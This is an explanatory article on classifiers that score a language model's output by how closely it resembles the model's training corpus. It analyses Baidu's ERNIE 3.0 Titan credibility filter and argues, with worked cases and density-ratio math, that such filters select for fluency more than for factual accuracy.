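# Classifiers that screen a language model's own output, and their effect on factual accuracy

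## Background: the faults of generated text and how a classifier can screen it

An origin classifier estimates whether a text comes from a language model or from the model's training corpus, the large body of mostly human-written text on which it trains. The classifier's output, called the credibility score, is a number between 0 and 1 that is high for text that resembles the corpus. Despite its name, the score is not a probability that the text is true. Developers can use the classifier to filter a language model's output. The model writes several candidate texts, the classifier scores them, and the system drops the low-scoring ones or keeps only the highest-scoring one. The Chinese company Baidu built such a filter into its model ERNIE 3.0 Titan in 2021.

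Generated text can have several kinds of faults, and a filter may catch one kind but miss another. Each kind arises from the way a language model generates text.

### How a language model continues a text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and computes new probabilities for the longer text. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. The opening text is called the prefix, and the text that follows it is the continuation.

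The units are strictly tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly coincide with words, whereas Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

In the example, "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

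This procedure has no step that compares a new sentence with the facts. Earlier sentences influence the probabilities, but no separate step tests whether the new sentence is consistent with those earlier sentences. Current models can write out a check of their own work, but they generate that check by the same procedure.

### Four ways for a passage to go wrong

Fluency means that a text reads naturally, without repetition or broken sentences. A self-contradiction is a conflict between two statements in the same text or conversation; *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) uses nearly the same definition. Source consistency means that a text agrees with a given document or data table, and factual accuracy means that its statements are true of the world.

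An invented example shows how the four faults differ. Someone asks a model for a short passage based on this note: "Everest. Border of Nepal and China. 8,849 m. First climbed 1935." The year is a misprint for 1953. A sound passage would be: "Mount Everest stands on the border of Nepal and China. Its summit is 8,849 metres above sea level." Each row below adds one fault to this passage.

| Fault | The spoiled passage | What is still in order |
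|---|---|---|
| Poor fluency | Mount Everest stands on the border of Nepal and China, of Nepal and China, of Nepal and China. Its summit 8,849 metres above sea level is. | The statements are true and agree with the note. |
| Self-contradiction | Mount Everest stands on the border of Nepal and China. Most climbers who reach the summit do so in May. Hardly anyone reaches it in May. | It reads naturally, and nothing conflicts with the note. |
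| Source inconsistency | Mount Everest stands on the border of Nepal and China. Climbers first reached its summit in 1953. | It reads naturally, has no contradiction and is true. |
| Factual error | Mount Everest stands on the border of Nepal and China. Climbers first reached its summit in 1935. | It reads naturally, has no contradiction and agrees with the note. |

The last passage is the difficult one for any filter because it is fluent, coherent and consistent with its source, but wrong by eighteen years. Detecting the error requires outside knowledge.

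A filter that removes self-contradictions also removes some falsehoods, because two conflicting statements about the world cannot both be true. It does not remove the many falsehoods that contradict nothing else in the text.

Real outputs show the same distinctions. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had several systems summarise BBC news articles in one sentence each. For an article on Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London, one system named a Conservative MP, "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. The same summary correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. All the summaries of that article were fluent and on topic. Across the study, annotators found content that the article did not support in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the material from outside the articles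 was wrong. Those systems are now out of date, but the distinction between agreeing with a source and being correct still applies.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucination from factual error, reserving "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the input or the training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, even though that answer was out of date by the end of 2024. A model does hallucinate if it is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and answers "Paris", because the answer is true but contradicts the document. Other papers use the word for any plausible falsehood, so a reported drop in "hallucinations" could mean fewer conflicts with the input or training data, or fewer false statements.

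### Why the procedure yields these faults

Always taking the most probable token produces the worst loops. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's model GPT-2 a prefix about unicorns in the Andes and searched for a highly probable continuation. The output soon became the name of a Mexican university repeated over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next.

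In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) give one explanation of how loops start in models that write out long chains of reasoning. Suppose the training text takes a useful next step 80% of the time and restates a known fact 20% of the time. If the model cannot tell the useful step from nine other plausible ones, training spreads the 80% evenly over all ten, at 8% each. Restating the fact, still at 20%, is then the most probable step, so a program that always chooses the most probable step will restate it repeatedly. The measurements fit this explanation. With this rule, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to competition mathematics problems, compared with 4% for the larger model whose outputs it had trained on.

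Drawing each token at random from the model's full set of probabilities breaks the loops but introduces nonsense. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have too much probability. If each draw has a 1% chance of landing on an unsuitable token, a passage of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the model then chooses every later token based on text that includes the mistake.

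As a remedy, Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p, say 0.9, and draws only from those. Related rules keep a fixed number of tokens (top-k) or sharpen the probabilities before the draw (a low "temperature"). But discarding the unlikely tokens can keep a model in a repetition loop. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, proved that for any p above one half, once the next token of a loop reaches probability p, top-p sampling leaves it as the only candidate, so the model cannot leave the loop at that position. They fed eleven open models spans of text repeated up to 200 times. With p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the spans stayed locked through the last ten repetitions, while none did with the full distribution.

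How often models get stuck in repetitive loops in ordinary use depends heavily on the task. In Chen and Wang's tests with default settings, prompts for prose led to loops in 0% of outputs from Qwen3-4B and 7% from Llama-3.1-8B, both small models. Prompts for structured output, such as records, led to loops in 21% and 16%, respectively. Repetition still occurs in 2026, but it is a narrower problem than it was for GPT-2.

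In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used OpenAI's o4-mini to find passages that contradicted each other. GPT-5 with reasoning made 0.113 consistency errors per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.520 and MiniMax-M1 made 3.447. The number of errors rose roughly in step with the length of the story. Errors also tended to occur where the probabilities were spread over many tokens, which is where the random draw has the most influence. The figures count only the conflicts that o4-mini found, so the true rates may be higher.

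Models also make false statements because some facts follow no pattern they can learn, and no sampling rule removes this cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, and 364 wrong dates fit the sentence as well as the right one. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained to match the distribution of its corpus should therefore produce errors even if the corpus contains none.

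The size of the effect depends on how often a fact occurs, so a very fluent model can still be unreliable on rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Kalai and Vempala (2023) first derived this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They found no such statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly, or about systematic matters like arithmetic. Later training can lower the error rate, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks work against this because they give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

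### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes. Developers give it examples with a label, 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and adjust its internal numbers so that its score p comes close to the label. The usual measure of the mismatch is cross-entropy, which the data-science course DS100 defines for a single example in this way:

loss = −log p if the label is 1, and −log(1 − p) if the label is 0

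For an example with label 1, the loss is about 0.11 when the classifier's score is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1 (using natural logarithms). Because confident mistakes produce a large loss, training pushes the classifier away from them.

A developer sets a threshold score, and the system accepts texts that score above it and discards the rest. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page that uses spam filtering as its example, warns that "The probability score is not reality". A filter for generated text can accept a bad text (a false positive) or discard a good one (a false negative).

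For example, a classifier might score ten candidate continuations, six good and four bad. The good ones score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, and the bad ones score 0.75, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Good texts discarded | Bad texts accepted | Good share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| 0.60 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 0.78 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 (100%) |

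The bad text with a score of 0.75 ranks above three good ones, so any threshold high enough to remove it also removes them. Raising the threshold removes more bad texts but also discards more good ones, and reducing both errors requires a classifier that separates good texts from bad more accurately. A developer who can easily generate more candidates will probably accept the loss of some good texts and set the threshold high.

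### Labels that cost nothing

People normally have to label a classifier's training examples. Maynez and colleagues trained annotators for their study and collected three judgments on each of 2,500 summaries. An origin classifier needs no annotators. The developer labels passages from the corpus 1 and passages written by the language model 0. The generated passages are the negative examples, which the classifier learns to score low, and the developer can produce as many as the available computing power allows.

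In *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018) used a model's own continuations as negative examples to steer it away from repetition and dull word choice. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) built a larger data set for detecting generated text in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*. For each sampling rule, they paired 250,000 passages from GPT-2 with 250,000 web excerpts of the kind GPT-2 had trained on. When GPT-2 used top-p sampling, their classifier correctly identified the origin of 192-token passages 81% of the time, and it mistook generated text for human writing about as often as it mistook human writing for generated text. The first error was more common than the second with top-k sampling, and less common when GPT-2 sampled from the full distribution.

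When such a classifier is used as a filter, every candidate it scores comes from the model, so a classifier that always recognised generated text would reject them all. The filter is useful only because some generated texts resemble the corpus more than others do, and that resemblance correlates with some quality that readers want. The link is clear for fluency, because loops and broken sentences are more common in a model's output than in the corpus, and a classifier can learn to give texts that contain them lower scores.

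Origin labels, which record whether a text came from the corpus or the model, are much less clearly linked to truth. A web page in the corpus with the misprint "1935" is labeled 1, and a generated sentence with the correct year is labeled 0. For their proof, Kalai and colleagues describe a classifier whose labels do separate valid statements from errors, but building one would require knowing which statements are valid. Origin labels don't require this knowledge. They may still carry some information about truth, since a model that invents birthdays probably produces more false ones than its corpus contains. But Ippolito and colleagues observe that automatic detectors are good at spotting statistical oddities and poor at judging meaning, and a wrong date is hardly a statistical oddity. Therefore, only measurement can settle whether a filter trained on origin labels makes a model's output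 more accurate or only more fluent.

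## The credibility classifier in Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan

In December 2021, Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, described a Chinese language model with 260 billion parameters. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) wrote that it was still hard to get texts that are "factually consistent with the real world", even from models as large as OpenAI's GPT-3. To address this, they added two tasks to the model's training. One taught it to write text with a requested genre, topic, sentiment, length and keywords. The other taught it to tell original paragraphs from generated ones, so that it could later rank its own outputs by credibility.

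### The training examples

Wang and colleagues sampled 2 million natural paragraphs as positive examples from the corpus of an earlier Baidu model, ERNIE 3.0. The corpus holds 4 terabytes of Chinese text from sources such as web pages, novels, legal documents and question-and-answer sites. To make a negative example, they took the first one to three sentences of a positive paragraph as the prefix and had ERNIE 3.0 write the rest, up to a limit of 512 tokens. If the limit cut the text off mid-sentence, they deleted the unfinished sentence.

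Each generated paragraph starts from the same opening as an original one, so the classifier cannot separate the two by subject. Deleting the unfinished sentence removes another easy clue the classifier could use, since few natural paragraphs stop mid-sentence. Wang and colleagues do not say which sampling rule ERNIE 3.0 followed, although the rule affects which faults the negative examples contain.

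Origin labels mark generated statements as less credible whether they are true or false, so they carry at most a faint signal about truth. To use that signal, the classifier would need factual knowledge, such as the year Everest was first climbed. A model with 260 billion parameters may well contain much of that knowledge, which is the best reason to hope that the classifier could catch factual errors. But the training doesn't require it to use that knowledge when a repeated phrase or an odd word choice reveals the text's origin just as well.

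The model that generated the negative examples was much smaller than Titan, which was trained on them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) had introduced it in *ERNIE 3.0* that July, with 10 billion parameters. They trained it to fill in hidden words and names, continue documents, restore the order of shuffled sentences, judge how far apart two sentences were in a document, and connect sentences with entries in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. None of these tasks compared original text with generated text, so the classifier was new in Titan.

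Using a finished model let Baidu generate negatives without waiting for Titan, but the classifier has to score text from a model 26 times the size of the one that generated its negatives. Classifiers often do worse on text from an unfamiliar generator. If Titan repeats itself less and writes smoother sentences than ERNIE 3.0, the faults that were most useful in training will also be rarer in the text the classifier has to sort.

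### The loss

To classify a paragraph, Titan processes it together with a special classification token. The network computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token, and the hidden state of the classification token serves as a summary of the paragraph. From this summary the model calculates the probability that the paragraph is original. Training minimises the following loss, given here in slightly simplified notation:

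Lₐ(Dₐ) = −Σₙ log P_θ( yₙ = I[xₙ ∈ D_original] | hₙ )

- Dₐ is the full set of examples, which consists of the original paragraphs, D_original, and the generated ones, D_generated. The sum runs over every paragraph in it.
- xₙ is paragraph number n, and hₙ is the hidden state of its classification token.
- I[xₙ ∈ D_original] is the correct label, which is 1 if the paragraph is original and 0 if ERNIE 3.0 wrote it. The variable yₙ stands for the label that the classifier has to predict.
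- P_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, and θ stands for Titan's parameters.

The loss formula is ordinary cross-entropy, and the credibility score is the probability that the classifier assigns to "original". If two original paragraphs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two generated ones score 0.2 and 0.7, they add 0.11, 0.51, 0.22 and 1.20 to the loss, for a total of 2.04. The generated paragraph that scored 0.7 accounts for more than half of the loss, so training pushes hardest to lower its score, even if every statement in it is true.

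Wang and colleagues call this a "self-supervised adversarial loss". It is self-supervised because the labels come from how they built the data, not from annotators. "Adversarial" is a looser description, because ERNIE 3.0 only supplied examples and did not learn from the classifier's scores. In a generative adversarial network, the generator is trained to fool the classifier while the classifier is trained to detect the generator's output.

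Titan uses the same parameters, θ, to generate text and to classify it, so training on origin labels also changes the parameters it generates text with. The loss could therefore affect Titan's output both by changing how the model generates text and by providing a score for choosing among finished texts. A test of the filter has to separate these two effects.

### The news detector that inspired it

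Wang and colleagues credit the idea to Grover, a model that writes news articles and can also detect machine-written ones. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news to study how propagandists might use language models, and described it in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). Their detector has the same basic design as Baidu's. They put a classification token at the end of each article and fed its hidden state into one extra layer, which labelled the article "Human" or "Machine".

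Zellers and colleagues trained the detector on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 generated articles and tested it on 8,000 others. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly labelled 92% of articles when the generator was a Grover model of the same size. The best detectors built on other models reached 73%. Larger detectors were more accurate, and larger generators were harder to detect. A Grover detector with 355 million parameters reached 80% against the largest generator, while the largest detector reached 99% against a generator with 355 million. These results support Baidu's decision to use Titan as its own classifier, since Grover's text was detected most accurately by a model of the same family and at least the same size. However, Zellers and colleagues trained their best detectors on text from the same generator they were tested against, which Baidu did not do.

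The two classifiers also serve different purposes. Grover's detector helps a moderator estimate whether a machine wrote an article, whereas Baidu wanted to find the most credible of several machine-written texts. Zellers and colleagues warned that their detectors "primarily leverage distributional features rather than evidence", meaning that they rely mainly on statistical traits of the wording. People judge an article by comparing it with what they know of the world, and Zellers and colleagues left building such knowledge into a detector to future work. They also pointed out that simple template systems already write truthful news, so machine origin does not imply falsehood.

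The survey of readers by Zellers and colleagues shows even more clearly that credibility is separate from truth, because Grover made propaganda more convincing without making it more true. Readers rated articles from propaganda sites at 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and rated Grover's rewritten versions at 2.42. They were asked whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which the researchers acknowledge mainly measures style.

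Wang and colleagues use "credibility" to cover both how convincing a text is and how accurate it is. They list coherence, clarity and veracity among its aspects, but as a sign of progress towards credible text they cite an experiment in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for *New York Times* articles. This comparison shows how convincing GPT-2's text was, not how accurate it was, because people can find an invented article credible.

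### What Baidu claimed and what it isolated

Wang and colleagues make a narrower claim when they explain the classifier than they do in their introduction. They write that the classifier makes it easy for Titan to discard texts "with repeating words, unfluent and conflicting sentences", which covers poor fluency and self-contradiction but not factual errors. Yet in both their introduction and conclusion, they present the two new training tasks as a way to obtain results consistent with the real world. Supporting that broader claim would require measuring how many false statements the filter removes, and they report no such measurement.

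Wang and colleagues ran one experiment that isolates the effect of the loss. They trained two small models, each with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, whereas the main part of Titan has 48 layers and hidden states of 12,288 numbers. Both small models trained on the same tasks as ERNIE 3.0, and one also trained on the origin labels. They then compared how quickly the two models learned to fill in hidden words in a text.

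Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the right word. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Perplexity fell faster in the model with the additional loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that separating original from generated text helps a model learn the distribution of "true natural sentences", where "true" means genuine, not factually correct.

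Faster training saves computing power, but the experiment tested how well the models predict hidden words in existing text. It did not test the quality of what either model writes, and it did not include any filtering. Wang and colleagues remark that the classifier can filter out texts of low credibility, but they give no figures for this. They do not report how often it correctly identifies a paragraph's origin, what share of Titan's outputs it rejects, or how the accepted texts differ from the rejected ones. Their sample outputs illustrate control over genre, topic and keywords. One is a fluent horoscope with no factual basis, which promises Libras good fortune with money at the end of December.

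### The human evaluation

The evidence closest to the factual claim is a human evaluation of outputs for 467 prompts in 13 tasks, including question answering, dialogue, recipes, poetry and news summaries. Annotators scored each output from 0 to 2 for fluency and for coherence, meaning that it fits the prompt. In tasks with a right answer, they also scored accuracy, giving 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a partly correct one and 2 for a correct one. Wang and colleagues report that average scores rose from ERNIE 3.0 to Titan, from 1.56 to 1.69 for coherence, 1.26 to 1.53 for fluency and 0.88 to 1.09 for accuracy.

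The average accuracy covers only four of the tasks, which have 118 prompts in total. In the reverse dictionary task, the model must name the word that fits a definition.

| Task (number of prompts) | Fluency: ERNIE 3.0 | Fluency: Titan | Accuracy: ERNIE 3.0 | Accuracy: Titan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (30) | 1.50 | 1.77 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Reasoning (30) | 1.60 | 1.93 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
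| Explaining terms (30) | 1.60 | 1.87 | 1.33 | 1.53 |
| Reverse dictionary (28) | 1.32 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 1.14 |

Titan's fluency was a poor guide to whether its reasoning was correct. Its answers to the reasoning questions were almost perfectly fluent, scoring 1.93 out of 2, but mostly wrong, scoring 0.37 for accuracy. Fluency also rose more than twice as much as accuracy on these questions, while on the reverse dictionary task accuracy rose by 0.21 and fluency hardly changed.

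With only 30 factual questions, the rise from 1.03 to 1.30 amounts to about eight points in total, equivalent to four answers changing from wrong to fully correct. The published table also appears to contain a copying error. CPM-1, an older Chinese model with 2.6 billion parameters, has the same three scores on factual questions as ERNIE 3.0, though it did far worse at explaining terms and in the reverse dictionary task. The averages printed for CPM-1 are lower than its listed scores would produce, while those for ERNIE 3.0 match, so the mistake is probably in CPM-1's entry and does not affect the comparison between ERNIE 3.0 and Titan.

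A different problem with the fluency scores is that they combine two kinds of fault, unnatural writing and contradiction, which a filter might treat very differently. According to the scoring guide, a text gets 0 if it is unnatural and contains contradictions, and 2 if it is complete, fluent and free of contradictions. The largest gain in the evaluation was in the fluency of single-turn dialogue, which rose from 0.58 to 1.46, but it is unclear from the scores whether Titan's replies became more natural, less contradictory, or both.

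### Why the gains cannot be credited to the classifier

Titan differs from ERNIE 3.0 in much more than the classifier. It has 26 times as many parameters, and it was also trained to write text to given specifications. The amount of training probably differed too, because Wang and colleagues describe the Titan they tested as "insufficiently pre-trained" and still in training. Larger models generally know more facts and write more fluently, so Titan would probably have beaten its predecessor without any filter. The evaluation includes neither a version of Titan trained without the loss nor a comparison of Titan's outputs with and without filtering.

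It is unclear whether the filter was in use. Wang and colleagues do not mention re-ranking in their account of the 467 prompts. In their methods for tests without task-specific training, they report using "top-1 sampling" for all generation tasks, which means that the model takes the most probable token at every step and produces a single output for each prompt. If the human evaluation also used this procedure, as the wording suggests, the classifier had no alternative outputs to rank.

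In automatic tests, Titan was much more accurate than ERNIE 3.0 even without re-ranking. The models had to answer questions from memory in WebQA, a set drawn from Baidu's question-and-answer site. On a 100-point scale that averages exact matches and partial overlap with the reference answer, ERNIE 3.0 scored 30.7 and Titan 45.3, with Titan giving only its top-1 answer to each question. Yuan 1.0, a Chinese model with 245 billion parameters, scored 40.5. Since Yuan 1.0 is similar in size to Titan and also did much better than ERNIE 3.0, size is a likelier explanation for most of the gain than the origin labels. Training on those labels may still have improved Titan's memory for facts, but the experiment with the small models did not test that.

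A direct test of the filter would have taken fairly little work. Titan could have generated ten answers to each factual question, and annotators could have scored both the answer with the highest credibility score and one picked at random. The difference in accuracy would measure what the filter adds, and the difference in fluency would show whether it mainly selects for style. Measuring how the loss changes the model itself requires a second model trained without it. Training one at Titan's size would have taken a lot of compute, but Baidu already had the two 12-layer models, one trained with the loss and one without, and could have compared the texts they generated.

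### Later ERNIE models

Baidu's more recent accounts of its models do not mention the method. The model card *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B* (2025) describes later training that consists of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and methods that teach it to prefer better answers to worse ones. The fullest recent description is the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model with about a trillion parameters that handles text, images, video and sound. Its text training consists of predicting the next token and several tokens beyond it, with no loss for telling original text from generated text. An adversarial classifier appears in the part of the system that turns pictures into tokens, where it helps make reconstructed images resemble real ones. Baidu also uses other models to remove unsafe or low-quality text from the training corpus, but it does not apply these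 filters to the model's answers.

Baidu gives no reason for the change. Instead of a credibility score, ERNIE 5.0's later training uses what the company calls a "unified verifier system" to score the model's responses during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, the training also tracks how often the model answers each question correctly. Correctness is a more useful label than origin for improving accuracy, but it requires a way to check the answer. The Decoder reported in *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* that Baidu first had ERNIE 5.1, released in May 2026, learn from several expert models and then applied reinforcement learning to dialogue and creative writing. The company considered the last step necessary because learning from the experts tends to make answers too polished and too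 alike.

ERNIE 5.0 is strong on factual questions. Baidu reports a score of 74.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one correct answer each, compared with 69.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 51.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Most of this knowledge seems to come from the initial training. On the Chinese version of the test, ERNIE 5.0 scored 90.1% before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and 86.0% afterwards, although the model was shown ten worked examples for the first score.

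## What a classifier of original versus generated text learns

Baidu published no figures for its filter, but the training loss alone determines the score that a perfect classifier of original versus generated text would give any passage. That score depends only on how probable the passage is under the corpus distribution and how probable it is under the model. Neither probability measures whether the passage is true, so the filter can make output more accurate only where true statements are relatively more common in the corpus than in the model's output.

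### The ideal score

Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of original and generated texts. A particular text x has probability p_corpus(x) among the originals and p_model(x) among the generated ones. If the classifier gives x the score D, then x adds an amount to the average cross-entropy loss that is proportional to

−p_corpus(x) log D − p_model(x) log(1 − D)

The first term becomes smaller as D rises and the second becomes smaller as D falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives p_corpus(x) / D = p_model(x) / (1 − D), and therefore

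D(x) = p_corpus(x) / (p_corpus(x) + p_model(x))

A classifier trained with cross-entropy loss on equal amounts of original and generated text minimizes its loss when its score for each text is the share of that text's appearances that are original. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) proves this for the classifier in a generative adversarial network, and the proof holds for any classifier with this loss. A text that is three times as common in the corpus as in the model's output should therefore score 0.75. Over four appearances, three original and one generated, that score gives a total loss of 2.25, while a score of 0.9 gives 2.62.

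Dividing D by 1 − D gives the odds that the text is original, and these equal the density ratio:

D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p_corpus(x) / p_model(x)

log-odds = log p_corpus(x) − log p_model(x)

A score of 0.5 means the text is equally common in both sources. A lower score means the text is more common in the model's output than in the corpus, which the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on adversarial networks describes as "the model density is too high". *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) derives the same ratio from Bayes' rule and adds a correction for unequal classes. If a developer uses four generated texts for every original, a text that is equally common in both sources scores 0.2. Its odds are then 0.25, and multiplying them by four recovers the correct ratio of 1.

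When original and generated continuations follow the same prefixes, as in Baidu's data, the probability of the prefix appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels. The score then compares how likely the continuation is to follow that prefix in the corpus with how likely the model is to generate it from that prefix.

If a model matched its corpus perfectly, the formula would give every text a score of 0.5. The filter would have no basis for choosing between texts, although the model would still reproduce every error in the corpus. If a text has zero probability under both the corpus and the model, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the classifier does not need to be defined for such texts, so training leaves their scores undetermined.

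### Four worked cases

*Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) uses the density ratio to resample a model's outputs. The model generates a batch, the classifier's odds determine each output's weight, and the program draws one output at random in proportion to the weights. With exact weights and a large batch, the drawn output follows the corpus distribution, because p_model(x) multiplied by the density ratio is p_corpus(x).

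A real classifier can detect only some of the differences between the two sources. If it can merely sort texts into groups, such as repetitive and non-repetitive, resampling gives each group the share it has in the corpus. Within a group all weights are equal, so the mix of true and false statements stays as the model wrote it. The accuracy after resampling is therefore the sum, over all groups, of

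(the group's share of the corpus) × (the model's accuracy within the group)

The following cases use invented numbers and assume an ideal score for each group.

| What the classifier can detect | Share of corpus | Share of output | Score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | true 95%, false 5% | true 70%, false 30% | true 0.576, false 0.143 | 70% | 95% |
| Repetition, unrelated to truth | repetitive 1%, other 99% | repetitive 20%, other 80% | repetitive 0.048, other 0.553 | 70% | 70% |
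| Repetition, more common in false outputs | repetitive 1%, other 99% | repetitive 20%, other 80% | repetitive 0.048, other 0.553 | 70% | about 75% |
| A common misconception | misconception 60%, correct 40% | misconception 50%, correct 50% | misconception 0.545, correct 0.444 | 50% | 40% |

Suppose the classifier tells original from generated text by whether it is true. Out of 100 outputs, the 70 true ones each have a weight of 0.95 / 0.70, or 1.357, for a total of 95. The 30 false ones each have a weight of 0.167, for a total of 5. A weighted draw therefore returns a true statement 95% of the time, the same rate as in the corpus. Even with this classifier, a statement that is certainly true scores only 0.576, because the model also writes many true statements.

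In this example, the classifier detects repetition, and repetitive outputs are false exactly as often as the others. Resampling cuts repetitive outputs from 20% to 1%, which readers would notice at once, but accuracy stays at 70%. The output also fits the corpus better, which is what Grover and colleagues set out to achieve, so it would score higher on their measure of success.

Now suppose that repetition is more common in false outputs, with repetitive outputs false half the time and the rest false a quarter of the time. Accuracy before resampling is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.75, which is again 70%. After resampling, it is 0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.75, or 74.75%. Accuracy rises even though the classifier has not detected any false claims and its scores are the same as in the previous case.

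The rise from 70% to 75% does not by itself show that the classifier recognises falsehoods. A better test is to compare its scores for true and false outputs that are equally free of repetition. The true outputs would score higher if the classifier detects truth, but the same as the false ones if it detects only repetition. A classifier that detects only repetition also cannot raise accuracy above the 75% that the non-repetitive outputs already have, however strictly a developer applies it.

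Suppose people who write about a subject state a misconception 60% of the time, and the model states it 50% of the time. Because the misconception is more common in the corpus, the classifier gives outputs that contain it a higher score, and resampling raises their share from 50% to 60%. Keeping the highest-scored of four outputs would be worse, because at least one of the four contains the misconception 94% of the time. A filter could cause this harm wherever later training has made a model more accurate than the text it first learned from.

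Actual classifiers fall short of the ideal score, so Grover and colleagues expect resampling to reduce the mismatch with the data but not remove it. Averaged over several measures of image quality, resampling reduced the mismatch by 23% for one image generator and 13% for another. They also warn that generated images often contain distinctive flaws that let a classifier identify them with very high confidence, and a repeated phrase could have the same effect in text.

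### How well classifiers detect generated text

Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, measured how much of this difference a classifier can detect in practice. They wanted to use the classifier's scores for resampling, and human raters somewhat preferred the resulting text. They used corpora of fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. Each example was 160 tokens long, with 20 or 40 tokens at one end either original or generated. The generator and the main classifier had about 200 million parameters each. They tested the classifier on text from a second generator, trained in the same way from a different random starting point.

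| Method | Books | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.4% |
| Sum of one learned weight per token | 59.8% | 58.6% | 56.3% |
| Generator's own likelihood | 57.1% | 50.8% | 50.5% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The generator's likelihood does barely better because log p_model(x) is only one of the two terms in the log-odds, and a text can be probable under the model simply because it is also probable in the corpus. The method that sums a weight for each token ignores word order, and its weak results suggest that most of the evidence lies in how words combine.

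Classifiers were much less accurate on corpora they had not been trained on. One trained on books was right 59.1% of the time on Wikipedia, and one trained on news was right 60.6% of the time on books. Training on all three corpora together largely solved the problem. Accuracy was then 90.4% on books, 88.5% on news and 80.9% on Wikipedia.

Changing the generator reduced accuracy less, which matters because Baidu trained Titan on the output of a much smaller model. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a classifier on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and tested it on text from the largest, which has 11 times as many parameters. Its accuracy was 90.2% when GPT-2 used top-k sampling and 91.8% when it sampled from its full distribution, compared with 95.0% and 99.0% for classifiers trained on the largest model's own text. Baidu's gap was wider, at 26 times, but a similar loss of accuracy would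 still leave a usable detector. When both the corpus and the generator were new to the classifier, accuracy on the largest GPT-2 was 79.2% with top-k sampling and only 61.3% with the full distribution.

These generators are obsolete, but detectors still do worse on unfamiliar text. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a detector with two billion parameters on text from 41 language models. They report F1 scores, which are out of 100 and penalise both missed detections and false alarms, of 98.0 on familiar data and 86.8 and 75.2 on two less familiar test sets.

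### Nonsense that scores as original

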